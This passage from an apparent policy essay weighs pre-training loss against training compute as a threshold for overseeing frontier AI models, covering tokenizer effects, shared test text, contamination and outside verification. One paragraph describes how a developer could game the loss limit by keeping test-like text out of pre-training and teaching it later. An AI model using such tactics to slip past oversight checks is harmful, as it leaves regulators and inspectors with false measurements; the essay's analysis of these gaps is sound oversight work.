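Small errors in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At a loss of 0.70, a difference of 0.024 corresponds to a factor of two in compute under the scaling law. The tokenizer change in the earlier example, which raised the loss from 0.90 to 1.00, would look like an eightfold reduction in compute. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss also varies with vocabulary size and the choice of test text.

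For now, the two companies' losses are not comparable. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Measuring both losses on the same text would help, and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the tokenizer's effect.

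A shared text would still favour some models over others. A model trained on more code will usually do better on a test made of code, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han similarly avoided comparing their models by loss because they had trained them on different datasets.

The test text would also have to stay out of the training data, because a model that has already seen it can remember it and get a lower loss. Such contamination makes a model look better on an ordinary benchmark, but here it would make the model look closer to the limit. A developer trying to stay below the limit would want a higher loss. It could, for instance, leave text that resembles the test out of pre-training and teach that material in a later stage that the test doesn't cover. Keeping the test text secret would make this harder, but someone would have to hold it and run the test.

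Training compute is easier to check from outside because it requires chips and electricity, which leave records. To check a reported loss, an inspector needs the pre-trained model, since reinforcement learning changes the predictions of the version that customers use. The test takes little compute. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters over ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on one H100 at 40% utilisation. It is harder to prove that the developer supplied the right model and not an earlier, weaker version.

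An outside inspector may also be unable to publish its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions. A single loss figure would reveal less than such evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now each published one.

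Neither training compute nor perplexity is enough to judge a finished model. Training compute can include reinforcement learning but doesn't measure how well the developer used the compute, while perplexity reflects better pre-training but not reinforcement learning. It is also hard to decide in advance which loss should be the limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.
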